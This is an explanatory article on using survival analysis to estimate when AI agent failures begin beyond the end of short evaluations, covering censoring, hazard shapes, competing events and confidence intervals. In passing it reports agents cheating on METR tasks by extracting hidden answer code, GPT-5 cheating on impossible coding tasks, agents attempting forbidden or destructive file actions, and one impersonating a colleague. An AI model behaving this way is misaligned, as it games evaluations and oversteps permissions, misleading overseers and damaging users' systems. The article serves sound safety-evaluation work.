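# Estimating when AI failures first appear from evaluations that end too early

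## What a run without a failure tells us

Suppose a developer runs an AI agent 300 times on long software jobs, for 10 hours each time, and checks whether it deletes a file that its instructions protect. It never does. A customer who plans to leave the agent working for four days then asks how likely this failure is by hour 100. The developer has 3,000 hours of records without this failure, but they all come from the first 10 hours of a run.

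Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for records like these. It studies the time until an event, when observation often stops before the event happens. Much of its vocabulary comes from the study of death, but the methods apply to any waiting time. The manual from the statistics software firm SAS gives the examples of how long diesel engines last and how long a person stays at a job.

The customer's question matters for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, because developers fix the failures they see. Evaluations are usually shorter than deployments, so developers can miss a failure that starts late and leave it unfixed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related case. A model trained for long-running tasks failed during internal use in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured,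 and the company built new evaluations from those failures.

### Onset times and censoring

A *run* is one continuous period of observing an AI system, from a defined start until a failure or the end of observation. Its *onset time*, T, is the time from the start to the first failure of the defined kind. The *window*, τ, is the longest time for which the evaluators observe runs, which is 10 hours for the developer above. A run is *right-censored* when observation ends before any failure. The evaluators then have only a lower bound on its onset time, which is the length of time they observed the run.

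The data must therefore record how long each run was observed and whether a failure ended the observation. The developer's 300 rows are identical, each showing 10 hours and no failure.

Most real data sets contain both kinds of row. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 episodes with eight language models in a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward, which ended the episode, or wait for a larger one at the end. The researchers counted taking the small reward as the failure. This happened in 17.6% of episodes, and those rows record the step at which the agent took it. The remaining 82.4% are right-censored at step 20.

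### Survival, hazard and cumulative hazard

Three functions describe the distribution of onset times, and anyone who has one of them can work out the other two.

The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that a run has had no failure by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises.

The *hazard* h(t) is the rate of first failure at time t among runs that have not yet failed. Unlike a count of failures per hour, it accounts for how many runs are left. If 100 of 1,000 runs fail in the first hour and 90 of the remaining 900 fail in the second, the count drops, but the risk to a surviving run is 10% in both hours.

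To get the hazard from the survival function, take a short interval from t to t + dt. The probability that a run first fails in that interval is S(t) − S(t + dt). Dividing by S(t) restricts this to runs that reached t, and dividing by dt turns it into a rate. As dt shrinks to zero, the result is

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t) = −(d/dt) ln S(t).

The *cumulative hazard* H(t) is the hazard added up from 0 to t, that is, its integral. Integrating both sides of the equation above, and using the fact that S(0) = 1, gives

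H(t) = −ln S(t), and so S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

In the lecture notes chapter *Survival Models*, Rodríguez (2010) suggests thinking of the cumulative hazard H(t) as the sum of the risks faced up to time t. H(t) has no upper limit, so it is not a probability. With a hazard of 0.002 per hour for 10 hours, H(10) is 0.02 and S(10) is 0.980, so just under 2% of runs fail. When H is this small, it nearly equals the probability of failure, but the two diverge as H grows. Half of all runs have failed when H reaches 0.69, and 95% when it reaches 3.

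This assumes continuous time. When time is divided into steps, as in Bogdanov and colleagues' work, the hazard at a step is the probability that a run fails there, given that it survived every earlier step. S is then the product of (1 − hazard) over the steps so far, and the sum of the hazards approximates −ln S only when the hazards are small.

### How a censored run enters an estimate

The *likelihood* of a set of records is their probability under a model (or their probability density, for exact times), seen as a function of the model's unknown parameters. To fit a model by maximum likelihood, we choose the parameter values that make the likelihood largest.

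A run that failed at time t had to do two things: get as far as t without failing, and then fail. It contributes h(t)S(t). A run censored at time c did only the surviving, and contributes S(c). If tᵢ is the time at which observation of run i ended, and δᵢ is 1 when a failure ended it and 0 otherwise, then, for runs that are independent of each other, the likelihood and its logarithm are

L = ∏ h(tᵢ)^δᵢ S(tᵢ), and ln L = Σ [δᵢ ln h(tᵢ) − H(tᵢ)].

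This formula assumes *non-informative censoring*. As Rodríguez states it, the fact that observation of a unit stopped at a given time must give no information about that unit's prospects after that time. A 10-hour limit set in advance meets this condition, but an engineer who stops runs when they start to look erratic violates it, because those runs are probably the closest to failing.

Two tempting mistakes are to drop censored runs as missing data and to count them as successes, as if the failure could no longer happen.

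An engineering example shows the size of the first error. In NIST's *A Weibull maximum likelihood estimation example*, from the reliability handbook of the US standards institute, 10 of 20 units failed at recorded times between 54 and 386 hours, and the testers removed the other 10, still working, at 500 hours. If we assume a constant hazard to keep the arithmetic simple (NIST fits a Weibull curve, described below), the maximum likelihood estimate of the hazard is the number of failures divided by the total hours of observation for all units. The failed units account for 2,771 hours and the survivors for 5,000, so the estimate is 10/7,771 per hour, or one failure per 777 hours. At that rate, 53% of units should survive 500 hours, and half did. An analyst who drops the survivors gets 10/2,771 per hour, or one failure per 277 hours, which predicts that only 16% survive 500 hours. Dropping the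 survivors biases the hazard upward because long-lived units are the most likely to outlast a test.

Treating the 10 survivors as successes errs in the opposite direction, because it assumes they would never break down. The testers know only that they had not broken down by hour 500. The factor S(500) accounts for the hours each survivor lasted without assuming anything about what happens afterward.

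Now apply the formula to the 300 runs. With no failures there are no hazard factors, and the whole likelihood is

L = S(10)^300 = exp(−300 H(10)).

The likelihood of the records depends only on the cumulative hazard at hour 10, not on the hazard after that. It is highest when the cumulative hazard is zero, so zero is the best-fitting estimate, but that estimate needs an upper limit beside it.

### Four shapes for the hazard

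Getting from hour 10 to hour 100 takes an assumption about how the hazard moves. The table gives four common ones.

| Shape | S(t) | h(t) | Course of the hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | exp(−λt) | λ | Constant |
| Weibull | exp(−(t/s)^k) | (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1) | Falls if k < 1, constant if k = 1, rises if k > 1 |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) | (β/t) · (t/h)^β / (1 + (t/h)^β) | Falls throughout if β ≤ 1, rises and then falls if β > 1 |
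| Delayed | 1 until t₀, then exp(−λ(t − t₀)) | 0 until t₀, then λ | Zero, then a jump |

Under the *exponential* shape, a run that has lasted 10 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just begun. The time in which half the surviving runs fail, like the half-life of a radioactive substance, is therefore always ln 2/λ. Only the total number of hours matters, so 300 runs of 10 hours provide as much evidence as 30 runs of 100 hours, and S(100) is S(10) to the tenth power. Assuming this shape would answer the customer's question at once, and that convenience is a good reason to be suspicious of it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the shape for AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) to explain how their success rates drop on longer tasks.

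The *Weibull* shape adds one parameter, k, which lets the hazard rise or fall over time. With k = 2, the hazard doubles whenever the elapsed time doubles, as in a part that wears out. With k = 0.5, each doubling of the elapsed time cuts the hazard by about 29%, as with a product whose defective copies break early and leave the sound ones running. The scale s is the time by which about 63% of runs have failed, whatever the value of k. For the customer's question, it is useful to know that the cumulative hazard grows by a factor of 10^k between hour 10 and hour 100, which is about 3 for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 1, and 100 for k = 2.

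In the log-logistic formula, h on its own is the median onset time, not the hazard function h(t). Half the runs have failed by t = h, whatever the value of β. When β is above 1, the hazard rises to a peak and then declines, and when β = 2 the peak is at the median. Long after the median, the hazard is close to β/t, so it keeps falling but never reaches zero.

Readers are most likely to know this curve from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes METR's fitted curve in this same log-logistic form, with the 50% horizon as h. We can use the formula for onset times but not METR's numbers, because t in METR's curve is the time a human would need for the task. A horizon of 10 human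 hours is therefore not evidence about an agent's tenth hour of running.

Fit alone can fail to settle the choice between the Weibull and log-logistic shapes. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* discusses an analysis of METR's data in which the two fit about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. Yet the Weibull estimate of the task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time is one twentieth of the log-logistic estimate. That disagreement is about very short tasks, where failures are rare, but the customer's difficulty has the same cause, which is that curves that agree where the data are dense can differ elsewhere.

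A *delayed* hazard is zero until some time t₀. In the table it is constant after that, though it could take any other course. For example, an agent's working memory might fill up after 20 hours, causing it to lose the instruction about protected files. The developer's 3,000 hours would then include no exposure to the failure, while thirty runs of 100 hours, the same total, would include up to 2,400 hours of it. With a delayed hazard, hours of testing are therefore not interchangeable, as they are when the hazard is constant.

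### Whether, when, and what happens afterwards

People who ask whether an agent is safe for long use may mean any of three questions, and we can answer some of them better than others from the data.

The proportion of runs that fail within the window is 1 − S(τ). When evaluators watch every run for the full window, they can estimate this proportion without knowing when the failures occurred, by dividing the number of failed runs by the total. The 300 clean runs are good evidence about this proportion.

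The timing of failures depends on how S(t) falls between the start of a run and τ. Two agents can both fail in 17.6% of episodes, one almost always at the start and the other almost always near the end, and a user who plans a longer job should worry more about the second. Bogdanov and colleagues report an initial claim rate of 6.2%, so roughly a third of the failures came at the very start. Late failures may also differ in kind from early ones. In the first six steps, 42.6% of the rationales that agents wrote before taking the reward cited impulse or craving, but in the last six steps only 16.0% did, while 19.7% cited fatigue. The researchers treat these rationales as behaviour and not as evidence of inner causes, which seems right, but the shift is still a reason not to assume that late failures are early failures that took longer. The 300 clean runs contain no onset times, so they cannot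 show when failures tend to occur.

S(t) for t beyond τ describes failures after the window, but a run that reaches τ without failing may never fail. Rodríguez gives the example of marriage, where a demographer can record who is still single at a given age without knowing which of them will marry later and which never will. If some runs would never fail however long they lasted, S(t) levels off above zero at their share of all runs, called the *never-failing fraction*. A censored run that would never have failed and one that was an hour from failing have identical rows in the data.

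This last question hardly arises for the marshmallow episodes, because the larger reward ends the task at step 20 and the agent can't give in after that. But the customer's agent will go on to hour 11, beyond the 10 hours covered by the developer's runs. The developer's likelihood, exp(−300 H(10)), is 1 both for an agent that will never delete a protected file and for one that deletes a protected file at hour 12 of every run.

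## Defining the failure, the clock and the end of observation

Each row in the developer's file records a time and whether a failure ended the run. Before the rows can be filled in, someone has to decide what counts as deleting a protected file, which clock measures the time, and what to record when a run ends for some reason other than the 10-hour limit. These decisions can change the final estimate a lot.

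### What counts as a failure

METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on its suite of software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating runs.

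| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, and only the labels on some runs differ. Excluding the disputed runs also affects the result. It left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. They are horizons in human time, not onset times, but an estimate of onset depends on labels in the same way.

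Suppose the agent tries to delete the protected file and the permission system blocks the command. A developer who wants to know what the agent tends to do should count the attempt, while a customer who worries about lost files should count only deletions. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, writes the hazard of a forbidden effect as e = a × b, where a is the probability that the agent makes a forbidden attempt and b is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Bouke cites an evaluation in which 23 of 25 runs attempted a prohibited action and 3 carried it out, so the failure rate is 92% if attempts count and 12% if only completed actions do. If the customer's permissions are looser than the developer's, b goes up, and estimating how much the failure rate would rise requires a record of blocked attempts. Even with that record, the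 estimate is rough, because a blocked agent may try something else.

Failure needs a definition separate from the benchmark's final score, because a run can be scored as solved and still include an unsafe action. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Their safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, most of them destructive operations on files, data or databases, and some of the 65 occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. A simple text search missed 77% of them. When a check misses a failure, the run is recorded as right-censored, so weak checks make an agent look safer. If the developer's check caught only one deletion in four, 300 clean runs would be about as informative as 75 clean runs with a perfect check.

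Evaluators should write their definition of failure before they see the results, and record the conditions it covers. They should also keep enough of each log to apply a different definition later. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim has meaning only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence may expire when the model, prompt or tools change.

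### Which clock measures the run

Whether an agent's run is long depends on the clock used to measure it. Evaluators can count the agent's steps, the tokens (pieces of text) it reads and writes, or the wall time (the hours that actually pass). Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague for the location of some code. It renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, and the agent made two changes to the systems around it.

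The choice of clock affects the hazard, which is a rate per unit of the clock, but not the probability of reaching a given moment in a run without failing. If the agent is taking r steps per hour at some moment, its hazard per hour is r times its hazard per step. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 per step throughout a run, and the agent takes 60 steps in the first hour but only 20 in the eighth, because it has more material to reread before each step. The hazard per hour then falls from 0.06 to 0.02. From the same records, an analyst using steps would correctly report a constant hazard, and an analyst using hours would correctly report that it fell by two-thirds.

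Runs also differ in speed, so no single conversion factor turns a curve in steps into a curve in hours. Comparing a hazard per tool call from one evaluation with a hazard per minute from another requires logs that record both tool calls and elapsed time.

Human-equivalent time, the clock METR uses for its horizon, is further removed from the run because it describes the task. It also depends on which person's time is used. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the horizon to what a new hire or an outside contractor could do, not an experienced employee who knows the project. An agent's log doesn't include human-equivalent time unless someone estimates how long each part of the work would take a person.

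The best clock is usually the one that tracks how the suspected cause builds up. That means tokens if the agent forgets its instructions when its context window fills, and wall time if a password expires overnight. Steps are convenient, but a high step count may be a symptom of trouble that has already begun. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

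The observation limit should use the same clock as the analysis. A 10-hour limit stops slow runs after fewer steps than fast ones. If runs are slow because the agent is stuck, and stuck agents are more likely to delete things, an analysis in steps loses its riskiest runs early, even though the evaluators fixed the limit in advance.

### When an error enters and when it shows

Suppose a script checks the protected files every two hours, finds them all at hour 4, and finds one missing at hour 6. The onset time is then *interval-censored*, meaning the evaluators know only that it lies between two times, L and R. The run contributes S(L) − S(R) to the likelihood, here S(4) − S(6). In a right-censored run, R is infinite, so the contribution is S(L). If the script ran only once, at hour 10, every failure would have the interval from 0 to 10, and the evaluators would know how many runs had failed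 but not when in those 10 hours each failure occurred.

This assumes that a check never misses a failure that has already happened. A missing file is easy to find, but a mistaken belief may leave no visible trace for a long time.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined runs of seven models with three agent programs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In each of 1,184 failed runs, they marked the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median about step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median about step 16). In one run, a command to enter the project's directory failed silently at step 2, so the agent built a whole website in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23.

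Wang and colleagues found an even longer delay, relative to the length of the run, in failed runs where several agents shared a task. In their main collection, the error occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the symptom appeared was 67% of the run's length. Some failures never show at all. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software engineering and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

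A delay between a failure's onset and its detection makes a clean record weaker evidence. If a failure begins at hour 8 but would not show until hour 12, the developer records the run as clean. If every failure took four hours to show, the 300 clean runs would limit the cumulative hazard only up to hour 6. And if evaluators record the detection time as the onset time, they will date the failures they do catch too late.

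#### How well people can date an error

Cohen's kappa is the usual measure of agreement between annotators. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Rahman and colleagues had two people independently look for the first mistake in each run, and their kappa was 0.77 for whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 for the step where the first one occurred. Zhao and colleagues report values from 0.78 to 0.94, but their two human annotators reviewed labels that a language model had drafted, and working from a shared draft probably raises agreement.

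Wang and colleagues used a language model as the annotator and have no figure for human agreement. In 88 runs with existing human labels, the model put the origin of the failure at the same step as the human label in 40, earlier in 37 and later in 11. The results differ partly because the model marked the earliest deviation that led to the failure, while the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented it. Rahman and colleagues tested six AI judges on finding the first mistake, and the best found it in only 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs.

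In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Evaluators who want an onset time for these runs have to define one themselves, for example as the first time the agent's work fails a fixed test.

Decisive errors are also a problem for survival analysis because whether an error is decisive depends on what happens later. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. If observation stops at step 10, evaluators can't tell whether an error at step 7 would have been decisive or the agent would have corrected it at step 11. The event should be one that evaluators can recognise from the run up to that moment, such as the first deletion of a protected file.

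The early medians should not reassure the customer either. They describe only failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps in Zhao and colleagues' data, so an error that tends to enter at step 500 had almost no chance of appearing in them.

### Why observation ended

The likelihood formula is valid when observation ends at a limit set in advance, provided the limit is measured on the same clock as the analysis. It is invalid under *informative censoring*, where observation ends for reasons related to how close the run was to failing.

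Zhao and colleagues planned 5,040 runs and left out 1,197, nearly a quarter, that ended abnormally or never completed, mainly because of problems with the infrastructure and the surrounding software. That was reasonable for a study of how agents behave. But if agents that are going wrong are more likely to fill a disk or overload a server, an estimate without those runs will make the agents look safer than they are.

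Wang and colleagues found a type of crash that was clearly connected to the content of the run. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and stopped the work. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. This count comes from a text search of the raw logs, so it does not depend on the language model's annotations.

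Agents also stop by themselves. In 18% of the failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' study, the agent gave up soon after the point from which it never recovered. An evaluator who recorded those runs as "stopped early, no failure seen" would count failures as clean runs. A monitor that halts suspicious runs can have a similar effect.

The bias can go in either direction. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* explains that patients may leave a medical trial because they are getting worse or because they have recovered. Similarly, an operator may halt an agent because it looks erratic or because its work is clearly almost done.

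Suppose a monitor halts 20 of 100 runs at hour 5, before any run has failed, and 8 of the other 80 fail by hour 10. How many of the 100 would have failed by hour 10 without the monitor?

- If the halted runs were no different from the rest, 10% of them would have failed too, and the answer is 10%.
- If none of the halted runs would have failed, it is 8%.
- If all of them would have failed, it is 28%.

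The records are identical in the three cases. A million runs with the same proportions would leave the same range, from 8% to 28%.

Tsiatis (1975), in *A nonidentifiability aspect of the problem of competing risks*, proved the general result. He considered an animal exposed to several risks of death and asked how long it would survive if only one of them existed. The experiment shows only when each animal died and of what. These data do not determine the answer unless one assumes that the times for the different risks are independent. The data cannot directly verify this assumption, because for any model in which the risks depend on each other, there is another with independent risks that produces exactly the same data. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence. In his example, the customary calculation gives results that "may have no resemblance to reality". Bedford and Meilijson,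 in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, restate the result for a machine with two failure modes, and the same reasoning applies to an agent that may fail or be halted.

Statisticians have found ways around the theorem, but each requires information or assumptions from outside the data. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, give conditions under which measured characteristics of each case make the answer identifiable within two families of models. *Smooth transformation models for survival analysis* describes a method that estimates the dependence between failure and censoring if that dependence follows an assumed mathematical form. Evaluators of AI agents can let a random sample of the flagged runs continue in a sealed test environment, a better option that doctors rarely have. If 10 of the 20 halted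 runs continued and 5 of them failed by hour 10, the estimate would be 8 failures plus about 10 among the halted runs, or 18%. This estimate requires no assumption about why the monitor chose those runs.

### Finishing the task as a competing event

Many runs end because the agent completes the job. A *competing event* is an outcome after which the failure can no longer occur in that run. Completion is a competing event if the agent shuts down afterwards. A safe stop, in which the agent reports that it cannot do the task and hands it back, is also a competing event.

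Bakoyannis, Zhang and Yiannoutsos (2020), in *Semiparametric regression and risk prediction with competing risks data*, name the two basic quantities that such data do identify. The *cause-specific hazard* is the rate of one kind of event among runs that have had no event of any kind. The *cumulative incidence* is the share of all runs that have had that event by a given time. The Aalen–Johansen estimator calculates the cumulative incidence of failure as

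F(t) = Σ S(j − 1) · dⱼ / nⱼ, summed over the intervals j = 1 to t.

Here nⱼ is the number of runs under observation at the start of interval j, and dⱼ is the number that fail during it. S(j − 1) is the estimated share of runs that have neither failed nor completed by the start of interval j. S(j) is S(j − 1) multiplied by one minus the proportion of the nⱼ runs that fail or complete during the interval. Runs that reach a limit during the interval are left out of nⱼ₊₁, but they do not count as failed or completed.

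In a simple example with 100 runs, the evaluators decide beforehand to observe some runs for two hours and the others for three, so any run that reaches its limit does so at the end of an hour.

| Hour | Runs observed | Failed | Completed | Reached limit | Share still going at start | Added to failure incidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 × 4/100 = 0.04 |
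| 2 | 80 | 4 | 36 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 × 4/80 = 0.04 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 × 2/20 = 0.04 |

The estimated incidence of failure by hour 3 is 12%. The same calculation gives 68% for completion, which leaves 20% of runs still going. A simple count gives 10 failures in 100 runs, or 10%, which is too low because it treats the 20 runs with a two-hour limit as if someone had watched them through the third hour.

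Another common shortcut is to treat completed runs as censored and apply the Kaplan–Meier method, which the next section explains. That gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 17.9%, which estimates the share of runs that would fail by hour 3 if no run ever finished. The estimate is valid only if runs that finish early are no more and no less prone to failure than the others, which is Tsiatis's untestable assumption again. A customer with a stream of jobs like those in the evaluation needs the 12% instead. The customer whose agent will work for four days without a natural end needs something closer to the 17.9%, and has to accept the assumption.

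The failure hazard in the table rises from 4% in the first hour to 10% in the third, yet each hour adds the same 4 percentage points to the incidence because fewer runs are left. Once every run has finished or failed, the incidence stops rising, but this does not mean that the agent has become safe. *No cure for cure models* gives a medical example where analysts who mishandle competing events could wrongly conclude that some patients will never have the event, even if they run formal tests.

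Competing events can also make it hard to explain an improvement. If the hazards are constant, with e for failure and h for all endings combined, the share of runs that eventually fail is e/h. A developer can lower this share by reducing e or by making agents finish or stop sooner. Bouke discusses a coding benchmark with impossible tasks in which OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. When the model could flag a task for a human, the rate dropped to 9%. The model may have flagged many tasks before it would have cheated, or the new option may have changed how it approached them from the start. The overall rates are consistent with both explanations.

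### What published evaluations record

Bouke's main contribution is an audit of whether published evaluations contain enough information for these calculations. He covered 102 evaluations, published between January 2025 and September 2026, in which an agent acts over more than one step and the evaluators measure behavior such as forbidden actions, shortcuts or stopping. He applied the same written questions to each one, and a script used the answers to determine which hazards a reader could estimate.

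In 79 of the 102 evaluations, the published results did not separate running out of budget from failing. A run that used up its allowed steps should be right-censored if the evaluators fixed the limit in advance. If it has the same label as failed runs, nobody can work out how many runs were still at risk at each step. The evaluations used 17 units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of wall time. Safe stopping was a separate outcome in 26 evaluations. In 90, the evaluators did not state whether the agent knew its budget, and knowing it can affect the agent's behaviour as the limit approaches.

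Only 26 evaluations released step-by-step records, 20 in full and 6 in part. Three of these clearly distinguished running out of budget from failure, and none contained everything needed to estimate the hazards of failure, completion and safe stopping together.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. One auditor did the main extraction, reading 67 of the evaluations in full, 29 in part or through another source, and 6 only as abstracts. A second extractor, working blind on a sample of 30, agreed with him only half the time on the attempt unit and on whether the evaluators had released step-level records. Bouke then rechecked 50 evaluations against their original material, including all 26 with step-level records, but the other 52 rest on a single reading. He also scored a distinction as absent when a publication did not mention it, so some evaluators may have better data than they published.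 Still, when he resolved every doubtful case in the evaluations' favour, none of those with step-level records met all the conditions.

### Fields to record

Bouke proposes a record with one row for each attempt. Pan and colleagues want a log that also links each run to the system configuration, human interventions and recovery outcomes. Estimating onset time requires at least the fields below. Logging every step is the safest way to keep them, because evaluators can rebuild a summary from the log but can't recover the log from a summary.

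| Field | What to write down |
| --- | --- |
| Failure definition | The exact rule, who or what applied it, and how often that check misses a failure |
| Attempts and effects | Every forbidden attempt, and whether it succeeded or the environment blocked it |
| System and task | Model version, agent software, prompt, permissions and task |
| Clocks | When the run started, and the step count, tokens and wall time at each step |
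| Limit | Its length, its clock, when the evaluators set it, and whether the agent knew it |
| Onset interval | The time of the last clean check and of the first check that found the failure |
| End of the run | The time and the reason: failure, completion, safe stop, giving up, monitor, crash or limit |
| Flagged runs | What triggered the monitor, and what happened in any run that continued afterwards |
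| Shared conditions | Which runs had the same task or environment, since their failures may not be independent |

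## Estimating the onset curve up to the end of the evaluation

Suppose evaluators run an agent ten times, for up to 20 hours each. The job is too long to finish in that time, so no competing event can occur. Three runs fail, at hours 2, 5 and 12. An outage cuts off one run at hour 6. The other six reach hour 20 without failing.

Up to hour 6, the evaluators can estimate S(t) by counting the runs that are still clean. Nine of the ten runs were still clean after hour 2, and eight were after hour 5. Counting no longer works at hour 12, because nobody knows whether the run stopped by the outage would still have been clean.

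### The Kaplan–Meier curve

The Kaplan–Meier estimator gets around this by treating survival to hour 12 as a chain of shorter survivals. At each time tⱼ when a run fails, let nⱼ be the number of runs under observation just before, and dⱼ the number that fail. The estimate multiplies together the shares that got past each failure time so far:

Ŝ(t) = ∏ (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ), over all tⱼ ≤ t.

| Hour of failure | Runs at risk | Failed | Share that got past | Ŝ(t) from this hour on |
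| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.686 |

The outage run counts among the runs at risk at hours 2 and 5 and then drops out. The curve is flat between hours 12 and 20, and the data support that because six runs were under observation the whole time and none failed.

There is another way to reach 0.686, which shows what the method does with the missing run. Bačák (2026), in *The Kaplan-Meier estimator as a limit function of Efron's self-consistency iterations*, sets out an idea that the statistician Bradley Efron published in 1967. A run that is known to be clean at time t counts as 1. A run censored earlier, at time c, counts as its estimated chance of still being clean, Ŝ(t)/Ŝ(c). At hour 12 there are six clean runs and one censored run, so

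Ŝ(12) = 6/10 + (1/10) · Ŝ(12)/0.80.

Solving this gives 0.686 again. The outage run counts as 6/7 of a surviving run, because six of the seven runs at risk at hour 12 survived that hour.

This step also assumes non-informative censoring. The right figure is 0.60 if the outage run was certain to fail by hour 12, and 0.70 if it was certain to last. Because only one run in ten was lost, the assumption can't change the estimate much.

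### Averages within the window

The *restricted mean survival time* is the average failure-free time when we stop counting at a fixed limit. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that limit. For the ten runs and a limit of 20 hours, it is

2 × 1 + 3 × 0.90 + 7 × 0.80 + 8 × 0.686 = 15.8 hours.

So if the evaluators stopped every run at hour 20, they would expect an average of 15.8 hours before either the first failure or the stop. This average is hard to interpret without knowing the 20-hour limit, since no agent could score above 20 hours.

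Three simpler calculations give quite different numbers.

The mean of the three observed failure times is 6.3 hours, but it leaves out the seven of ten runs that ended without a failure. The mean can also fall when the agent does better. If the run that failed at hour 12 had instead reached hour 20 without failing, the mean would drop to 3.5 hours.

Counting all ten runs as if they had failed when observation ended gives 145/10, or 14.5 hours. This is too low as an estimate of the mean onset time because it assumes that all six clean runs failed at hour 20. It is much closer to the restricted mean, where a clean run also counts as 20 hours. The remaining gap of 1.3 hours comes entirely from the outage run, which counts as 6 hours in the simple average but 18.9 under the Kaplan–Meier curve, the average for a run that has already lasted 6 hours.

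The exponential estimate handles the censored runs correctly. Three failures in 145 run-hours is a hazard of 0.0207 per hour, which implies a mean onset time of 48 hours. Inside the window, the model fits the data well, with an S(20) of 0.66 and a restricted mean of 16.4 hours. But 32 of the 48 hours are area under the curve after hour 20, where there are no observations, so that part of the estimate depends on the hazard staying constant.

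The median is the time at which the survival curve falls to 0.5. This curve never falls below 0.686, so the right entry in a results table is "not reached". The evaluators can still report an earlier quantile, such as the 5 hours by which a fifth of runs had failed. The exponential model would give a median of 34 hours, but that also lies outside the window.

Medical researchers face the same problem. *Cancer patient survival can be parametrized to improve trial precision* describes an analysis of random groups of 20 to 100 patients drawn from large trials. When the event was death, the usual estimates of survival at 12 months were uninformative in 20% to 40% of trial arms. Fitting a Weibull curve gave informative estimates in those arms, but it required assuming the curve's shape.

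### Greenwood's variance

Ten runs are few, so the curve needs a margin of error. The standard formula is Greenwood's:

Var[Ŝ(t)] = Ŝ(t)² · Σ dⱼ / (nⱼ(nⱼ − dⱼ)), over all tⱼ ≤ t.

At hour 20 the sum is 1/90 + 1/72 + 1/42 = 0.0488. Its square root is 0.221, and multiplying by 0.686 gives a standard error of 0.151. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 0.39 to 0.98.

At hour 2 the same method gives an interval of 0.71 to 1.09, but a probability can't exceed 1. For small samples, analysts therefore often calculate the interval on a transformed scale and convert it back, as *Meta-analysis of median survival times with inverse-variance weighting* (2025) explains. With the log-minus-log transformation, the interval at hour 20 becomes 0.30 to 0.89. The lower end drops by 9 percentage points with the same data, which shows how rough these intervals are with ten runs.

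A transformation doesn't correct the variance estimate. Fay, Mateja and Grieco (2026), in *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint*, point out that the variance from Greenwood's formula tends to be too small and changes only when a run fails. Suppose another outage had stopped five of the six remaining runs at hour 13. Only one run would then provide evidence about hours 13 to 20, but the estimate at hour 20 would still be 0.686 and its standard error 0.151.

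The statistician Richard Peto proposed an alternative that does account for the loss. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* gives his *effective sample size*, which is the number of runs still at risk and clean, divided by Ŝ(t). We then treat the estimate as a simple proportion from a sample of that size. With six runs left at hour 20, the effective sample is 8.75 runs and the standard error is 0.157, close to Greenwood's. With one run left, the effective sample is 1.5 runs and the standard error is 0.38. An interval that reflects this uncertainty would cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

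A customer planning long jobs usually cares about the late part of the curve, where fewer runs remain. Starting with a large sample does not prevent this. Fay and colleagues plot data from a colon cancer trial with about 300 patients in each arm, all followed for at least five years and some for more than eight. Different methods for calculating confidence intervals agree while many patients remain, but their lower limits diverge as the numbers shrink.

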